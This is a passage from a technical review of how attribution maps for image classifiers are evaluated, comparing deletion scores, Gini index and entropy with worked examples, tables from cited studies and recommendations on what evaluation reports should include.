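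Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox results reflect a limit of all attribution maps. A map may show that the classifier looked at the ears, but not which feature of the ears mattered. The researchers cut out the highlighted patches and used a neural network to measure how similar the patches from the two classes looked. The similarity was between 0.38 and 0.41 for the foxes and at most 0.31 for the huskies. The leaves fit this explanation less well, because Integrated Gradients still helped there despite a similarity of 0.41.

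Fel (2024) also concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, that attribution maps are good enough for finding biases in simple cases but fail in complex ones. He therefore turned to methods that try to identify what the network recognises as well as where.

### Preference and trust

Recent papers often assume that concentrated maps help people. *Smaller is Better* (2025), on pruned networks for vehicles, states that a higher Gini index makes explanations more comprehensible. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of methods for object detection, makes a similar claim about the highest score divided by the average. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* is more careful and notes that entropy may not match what people mean by complexity.

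The user study by Bhusal and colleagues supports part of the assumption, since participants preferred the less noisy maps of adversarially trained networks. It also shows why preference is a poor substitute for understanding. Participants rated how far each map led them to trust the network's classification, and the average on a five-point scale was 2.02 for normally trained networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. They trusted the adversarially trained networks more because the maps looked better, even though these networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on the study's two image collections. The faithfulness of the gradient maps, measured with ROAD, barely differed between normal and adversarial training, at 0.22 and 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.20 and 0.23 on CIFAR-10.

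*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that users may also reject a correct map if it reveals that the classifier relies on something irrelevant. If a classifier relies on the snow behind a husky, a map that highlights the snow looks wrong to someone who expects it to highlight the dog, even though it shows what that person needs to know.

Two other studies gave participants a task as well as asking for their opinions. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people heatmaps of images with at least two objects, with and without a correction for misplaced attribution, and asked which object the model was focusing on. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from the part of the image that a map had selected. Every method revealed an equal area, so none could gain an advantage by showing more of the picture. Both tasks test whether people can recognise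 an object from a map, rather than whether they can predict how the classifier will treat a new image.

None of these user studies varied only the concentration of a map. Raising every score to a power would do this, since the pixels keep their ranking and positions. Researchers could show different versions to different groups and ask each group to predict the classifier's answers, the task Colin and colleagues used.

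## Reading the three scores together

The deletion score depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, whereas the Gini index and the entropy depend only on the sizes of the scores. Any map of non-negative scores can be split into a ranking of the pixels and a sorted list of values, and any ranking can be combined with any list. For example, assigning Map B's values to the pixels in Map C's order produces the map (1, 8, 27, 64).

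| Map | Deletion score | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.280 |
| B: 64, 27, 8, 1 | 0.375 | 0.52 | 0.887 |
| C: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1.280 |
| B reversed: 1, 8, 27, 64 | 0.625 | 0.52 | 0.887 |

A map's Gini index and its deletion score do not constrain each other. Any link between them in practice comes from how particular methods and networks behave, and only experiments can establish it.

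Any strictly increasing function of the scores preserves the ranking. Taking the square root of Map A's scores lowers its Gini index to 0.13, and cubing them raises it to 0.52, but the deletion score stays at 0.375. A function that sets all low scores to zero is not strictly increasing. It creates ties, so the map no longer determines the order in which to delete those pixels. Cubing also preserves the ranking of signed scores, but squaring can change it. For example, squaring turns −4 into 16 and 3 into 9, which reverses their order.

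Completeness, the rule that the scores must add up to the change in output, doesn't determine the sizes either. Dividing Map B's scores by 10 gives 6.4, 2.7, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 10, as Map A's scores do.

### The same ranking with three degrees of concentration

A study of tabular data shows the same effect as the four-pixel example. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) fitted a linear model to the log prices of 807 mobile phones, using seven characteristics. They divided importance among the characteristics in three ways: by share of the variance in the predicted prices, by average absolute LIME score, and by average absolute score under SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value. They then set the characteristics to a baseline value, most important first, and averaged the change in the prediction over all steps and 150 phones.

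| | Variance shares | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.466 | 0.425 | 0.382 |
| Storage | 0.300 | 0.259 | 0.280 |
| Battery | 0.163 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| Main camera | 0.067 | 0.126 | 0.148 |
| Front camera | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| AOPC (higher is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Gini index | 0.616 | 0.556 | 0.531 |
| Entropy, from the shares above | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.38 |

All three methods give the other two characteristics zero. A random order has an AOPC of 0.666, so the shared ranking is clearly good, but the AOPC can't show which set of sizes is right. This matters to anyone who reads the numbers as shares, because the main camera's share is more than twice as large under LIME as in the first column.

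The difference arises in much the same way as the one between Maps A and B. The LIME shares are proportional to the absolute regression coefficients. The variance that a characteristic explains by itself is proportional to the square of its coefficient, and squaring exaggerates the differences. (The variance shares also include an adjustment for characteristics that vary together.)

Delbianco and Tohmé prefer the variance shares because rating, storage and battery together explain about 91% of the variance, but SHAP gives them only 86% of the credit. This comparison, which doesn't involve deletion, does test the sizes of the attributions, but only for someone who accepts that variance is what should be divided.

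The second model forecasts the sizes of retail orders from 15 features. On this model, a Shapley division of the variance had a Gini index of 0.581 and an AOPC of 0.380. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, was much less concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.257, but slightly more faithful, with an AOPC of 0.390.

### All three scores on six image classifiers

Myana and colleagues report all three scores for images. Their method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), moves from a black image to the actual image in 200 steps and divides the change in output at each step among the pixels. Its closest rival, IDGI, divides the change in proportion to the squared gradient. ERIG gives pixel i the share

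w_i = exp(g_i² / τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j² / τ)

where g_i is the gradient at pixel i and τ is a setting called the temperature, usually 3. If all the squared gradients are small compared with τ, the shares are almost equal. A pixel whose squared gradient is far above τ gets a much larger share. The "entropy" in the method's name refers to these shares, which are as even as possible for a given average squared gradient. It doesn't refer to the complexity of the finished map.

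| Network | Deletion: IDGI, ERIG | Gini: IDGI, ERIG | Entropy / ln d: IDGI, ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.321, 0.327 | 0.835, 0.747 | 0.891, 0.875 |
| EfficientNet | 0.431, 0.456 | 0.812, 0.732 | 0.921, 0.896 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.364, 0.363 | 0.794, 0.713 | 0.939, 0.896 |
| ViT-Base | 0.494, 0.490 | 0.930, 0.841 | 0.921, 0.823 |
| EVA-02 | 0.542, 0.537 | 0.886, 0.798 | 0.940, 0.864 |
| DeiT3 | 0.562, 0.556 | 0.913, 0.818 | 0.918, 0.852 |

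ERIG and IDGI have nearly equal deletion scores, where lower is better. ERIG does better on four of the six networks, but IDGI's average over all six is about 0.002 lower. Of the six methods tested, IDGI has the highest Gini index on five networks and is just behind Guided Integrated Gradients on MobileNetV4. ERIG's maps are the most concentrated by entropy on every network.

The researchers attribute the conflict to the shape of the maps. They think IDGI's few extremely high-valued pixels raise its Gini index, while ERIG's faint background lowers its entropy. This explanation doesn't seem to fit the formulas. In a full-size map, a faint background usually affects the Gini index more than the entropy, and a few extremely high-valued pixels can greatly lower the entropy when the Gini index is already close to its maximum.

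A simpler explanation is that Myana and colleagues computed the Gini index and the entropy on different versions of each map. For IDGI on ViT-Base, the table lists a Gini index of 0.93, which would limit the normalised entropy of the same map to about 0.78, but the listed entropy is 0.92. The other five networks have the same mismatch, so the table can't show that the two metrics disagree about the same map.

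Converting zero scores to mid-grey may also explain why the other four methods, which produce both positive and negative scores, all have normalised entropies between 0.996 and 0.999. ERIG and IDGI never give a pixel a negative share of a step, so most of their scores probably have the same sign, and the background of their maps is probably mostly dark.

Subtracting a map's minimum for display is especially risky for a method like ERIG, because all pixels approach the same score as τ grows. For example, raw scores of 1.003, 1.002, 1.001 and 1 have a Gini index of 0.0006, but subtracting the minimum raises it to 0.42. The Gini index and entropy of ERIG's raw scores would show whether its maps are concentrated or only look that way after the subtraction.

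ERIG also localised objects much better than IDGI. On ResNet101, the average overlap with human outlines of the object (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.162 for ERIG and 0.021 for IDGI. The researchers take this as evidence that IDGI concentrates on noise. But they computed the overlap by rescaling each map to between 0 and 1 and selecting the pixels above a series of thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. If a few pixels have much higher values than the rest, most thresholds select very few pixels. In the four-pixel example, a threshold of 0.3 selects three pixels of Map A but only two of Map B, although both maps rank the pixels identically. IDGI's low overlap may therefore be partly another effect of its concentration.

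### How closely the metrics agree

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 metrics on nine attribution methods and three dummy methods that ignore the classifier (*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*). They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, averaged each metric over the images, and compared the resulting rankings of the methods using Kendall's τ.

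The Gini index and entropy gave almost the same ranking. Kendall's τ was 0.97 for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG-16 on ImageNet, and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.97 means the metrics ordered one pair differently, and 0.94 means they ordered two differently. Stassin and colleagues treat metrics with a τ above 0.9 as potentially redundant.

The tables by Myana and colleagues give a very different result. Kendall's τ between the Gini index and the entropy, calculated from them for the six methods on each network, averages 0.00 over the six networks. The most likely cause is again the use of different arrays, although crossing Lorenz curves can also make the two metrics disagree on individual images.

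In the same tables, ERIG and IDGI account for nearly all of the correlation between concentration and faithfulness. With the better end of each scale counted as high, Kendall's τ with the deletion score, averaged over the six networks, is 0.40 for the Gini index and 0.61 for the entropy. Without those two methods, the values fall to 0.00 and 0.12. Guided Integrated Gradients is a clear counterexample to the link, since it has one of the three highest Gini indices on every network and the worst deletion score on five of the six.

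### Dummy maps

A dummy map is made without the classifier and can't explain it, so a test of faithfulness should normally give the map a poor score. Stassin and colleagues used three dummy maps: random values, the edges found by a Sobel filter, and a bright spot in the centre of the image.

A concentration metric can easily give such a map an excellent score. For a 224 × 224 map, the Gini index and the entropy follow directly from the way the map is made:

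| Dummy map | Gini index | Entropy | Effective number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 10.63 | about 41,400 |
| Central spot, standard deviation 10 pixels | 0.97 | 7.44 | about 1,700 |

The central spot is the same for every image and classifier, yet its Gini index is higher than any average that Myana and colleagues report. Its deletion score might beat that of a random order, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A central spot is therefore a useful second control for the deletion test, and probably a stricter one than random values.

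The deletion test doesn't always detect dummy maps either, as Nieradzik and colleagues found with random noise. Adding the Gini index and the entropy doesn't fix this, because neither measures faithfulness.

### Whether concentration costs faithfulness

Cubing the attribution scores makes a map more concentrated but preserves the pixel ranking, so the deletion result doesn't change. Setting low scores to zero can change the result because it discards part of the ranking.

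Gong, Dou and Farnia, in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, open with an example that seems to show a large cost.

| Map | Gini index | Relative AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.42 | 100% |
| The same map after sparsification | 0.72 | 17% |
| Plain gradient of an adversarially trained network | 0.70 | 100% |

The relative AOPC compares a map with the plain gradient. The adversarially trained network's map is itself a plain gradient, so it scores 100% by definition. A score of 100% means that nobody altered the map afterwards, but it doesn't show that the map is as faithful to its network as the first map was to the original one. The score therefore doesn't support their conclusion that adversarial training makes maps more concentrated without any loss of fidelity.

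Sparsification does lower the AOPC, by an amount that depends on how many removal steps are run. In a further comparison, sparsifying the gradient map lowered the AOPC by 3% after 20 steps, 19% after 50 and 36% after 100. This would be expected if sparsification sets low scores to zero, because the first removals would be the same as before and the two curves would separate only once the pixels with non-zero scores ran out. A sparsified version of SmoothGrad had already lost 25% after 20 steps, so the sparsification must also have changed the order of the top pixels.

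Gong and colleagues also trained networks with several penalties on the gradient. As in the theory by Lunk and colleagues, training against small changes to every pixel acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient values (the ℓ1 penalty). Other limits on the changes lead to other penalties. The group penalty takes the Euclidean length of the gradient within each patch of pixels and adds up these lengths. If pixels 1 and 2 form one patch and pixels 3 and 4 another, the gradients (3, 3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 3, 0) have the same sum and the same Gini index. The group penalty is 4.2 for the first and 6 for the second, so it favours gradients concentrated in one patch. The elastic-net penalty combines the absolute values with their squares.

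They measured faithfulness with DiffROAR. This test removes the top-ranked pixels from all images and trains a new network, does the same with the lowest-ranked pixels, and compares the two networks' accuracy. A higher value is better. These are some of the results for ImageNette:

| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.465 | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| ℓ1 penalty, weak | 0.567 | 2.95% | 90.5% |
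| ℓ1 penalty, medium | 0.620 | 2.12% | 84.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty, strong | 0.655 | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Group penalty, weak | 0.501 | 2.57% | 86.8% |
| Group penalty, strong | 0.527 | 0.40% | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, best DiffROAR | 0.574 | 3.24% | 87.7% |

As the ℓ1 penalty gets stronger, the Gini index keeps rising, but DiffROAR rises at first and then falls. Across the thirteen networks in the paper's table, the rank correlation between the two is only 0.12. A modest increase in concentration may well go with a better ranking, but more concentration is not always better. DiffROAR depends on retraining, so it shares ROAR's weakness of measuring what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels.

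An experiment with artificial images shows that a concentrated map may leave out less important regions. Each image had decisive features, a less important region that showed only where the object was, and an uninformative background. Elastic-net training raised the share of the decisive features that the map found from 44% to 66%. But when the researchers scored all three levels of importance, the share found fell from 9.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to the sparser maps also dimming the less important region. The dimming is an error only if the network trained with elastic net still used that region, which the experiment doesn't establish.

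Concentration can also distort measures of stability. A sparsified version of SmoothGrad seemed stable when whole maps from two separately trained networks were compared by structural similarity, but the highlighted pixels were in different places. The maps looked similar largely because most of each map was empty.

### Pruned networks

Pruning removes some of a network's weights, often the smallest, and is usually followed by retraining. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette and pruned it by up to 70%. Its accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. They measured concentration with the Gini index and faithfulness with the AOPC of ROAD curves.

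| Method | Gini index peaks at | AOPC peaks at |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 10% pruning | 20% pruning |
| Integrated Gradients | about 20% pruning | 50–70% pruning |

The Gini index and AOPC peak at similar pruning levels for the gradient, but far apart for Integrated Gradients. The Integrated Gradients maps were most concentrated at 20% pruning, but their faithfulness had hardly changed at that level. Their AOPC was highest at pruning levels where the researchers saw more noise in the maps. Choosing a network by the Gini index would therefore have missed the maps with the best AOPC.

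*Smaller is Better*, a study of traffic-sign classifiers by some of the same researchers, lists greater sparsity among the benefits of pruning, but its measurements don't support this. On the American sign collection LISA, pruning a trained VGG-16 raised or lowered the Gini index by at most 0.01. Pruning before training lowered it by 0.04 to 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that the index shows no clear gain and rely on their visual impression that the maps are cleaner.

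For SmoothGrad on LISA, the three networks pruned before training had the steepest ROAD curves. Their maps were less concentrated than those of the unpruned network, with Gini indices lower by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.21. If a steeper curve means a more faithful map, the less concentrated maps were more faithful here.

Both pruning studies compare ROAD curves from different networks, which makes the steepness of a curve hard to interpret. The networks pruned before training were less accurate (91% to 95%, against 98% for the unpruned one), and their predictions may fail sooner whichever pixels are removed. The researchers conclude from an unpruned ResNet-18's almost flat curve that its maps are unfaithful, but the network may just tolerate missing pixels well. A curve for each network with pixels removed in random order would help show whether the differences come from the maps or from the networks'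 tolerance of missing pixels.

### Averaging ranks

Averaging each method's ranks on the three metrics gives concentration about two thirds of the weight and faithfulness one third, because the Gini index and the entropy both measure concentration and usually give nearly the same ranking.

In the four-pixel example, this procedure ranks the reversed Map B above Map A, even though Map B's order is wrong. Map A has the better deletion score, but Map B has the higher Gini index and the lower entropy.

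| Map | Deletion rank | Gini rank | Entropy rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| B reversed: 1, 8, 27, 64 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

Dropping either compactness or entropy avoids counting concentration twice, but raising a map's scores to a high power can still improve its rank on the remaining metric without adding any information about the classifier. A method that ranks first on all three metrics may therefore lead on compactness and entropy because of how its scores are scaled.

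Ranks also don't show the size of the differences. On ViT-Base, ERIG's deletion score is 0.004 better than IDGI's, and IDGI's is 0.154 better than the next method's, but each gap counts as one rank.

It is better to use the scores in sequence. The deletion score comes first, and methods that don't beat a random deletion order and a dummy map are dropped. Among methods with practically equal deletion scores, the more concentrated map may be preferable if a person has to read it, though part of the difference in concentration may disappear if the maps are displayed on a different scale.

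### Testing the sizes directly

None of the three metrics tests whether the sizes of the attribution scores are right. Faithfulness Correlation, which Stassin and colleagues include, comes closer to testing this because, like μFidelity, it correlates the total attribution of each set of pixels with the fall in the classifier's output from replacing that set.

In the four-pixel example, removing each pixel alone lowers the output by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The correlation between these drops and a map's scores is 1 for Map A, 0.95 for Map B, −1 for Map C and −0.95 for the reversed Map B. The correlation depends on both the order and the size of the scores, but much more on order. Map B's large exaggeration lowers its correlation by only 0.05.

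Comparing the size of each score with the drop in output is more revealing. When Map B's scores are scaled to add up to 10, pixel 1 has a score of 6.4, but removing it lowers the output by 4. For a deep network, the drop depends on the replacement value and on which other pixels are already missing, so this comparison tests the sizes of the scores only for that kind of removal.

### What to report

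Two deletion scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same procedure, and the same is true of two Gini indices or two entropies, so a report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation.

For the classifier and the images, it should state:

- the network and its exact weights;
- the number of images, how they were chosen, and whether misclassified ones were left out;
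- the class that the maps explain, and whether the evaluation tracks its logit or its probability.

For the maps:

- the settings of each attribution method, including any reference image;
- how the colour channels were combined, whether the scores kept their signs, and how coarse maps were enlarged;
- any clipping, thresholding or rescaling, and whether all three metrics used the same array.

How much the reference image matters can depend on the network. When Myana and colleagues replaced ERIG's black reference with normally distributed noise, the overlap with the object's outline fell from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02 but only from 0.162 to 0.158 on ResNet101.

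For the deletion test:

- the order of removal, the replacement value, the number of pixels removed at each step and the point at which removal stops;
- the treatment of tied scores;
- the formula for the area, and whether the curve was divided by its starting value;
- the score of a random order on the same network and images.

The report should give the number of pixels in the array for both concentration metrics, and the base of the logarithm and any normalisation for the entropy. The effective number of pixels is easier to understand than the entropy and takes no extra work. If space is short, one of the two concentration metrics is usually enough.

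Differences between methods should be reported with an uncertainty calculated from the score differences on individual images. Myana and colleagues report a wide overlap between the deletion scores of ERIG and the strongest competing method, but this overlap can't replace that uncertainty because it includes the variation between images.

The software and its version belong in the report too, because libraries sometimes use the same name for different formulas. Publishing the raw maps would let anyone recompute the Gini index and the entropy without running the classifier, which would settle most of the remaining questions.

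A complete entry for Map A could read: "The deletion score is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for a random order. It is the normalised area under the output curve as pixels are replaced with black one at a time, highest scores first, until none remain. The Gini index is 0.25 and the effective number of pixels is 3.6 out of 4, both calculated from the unscaled absolute scores."
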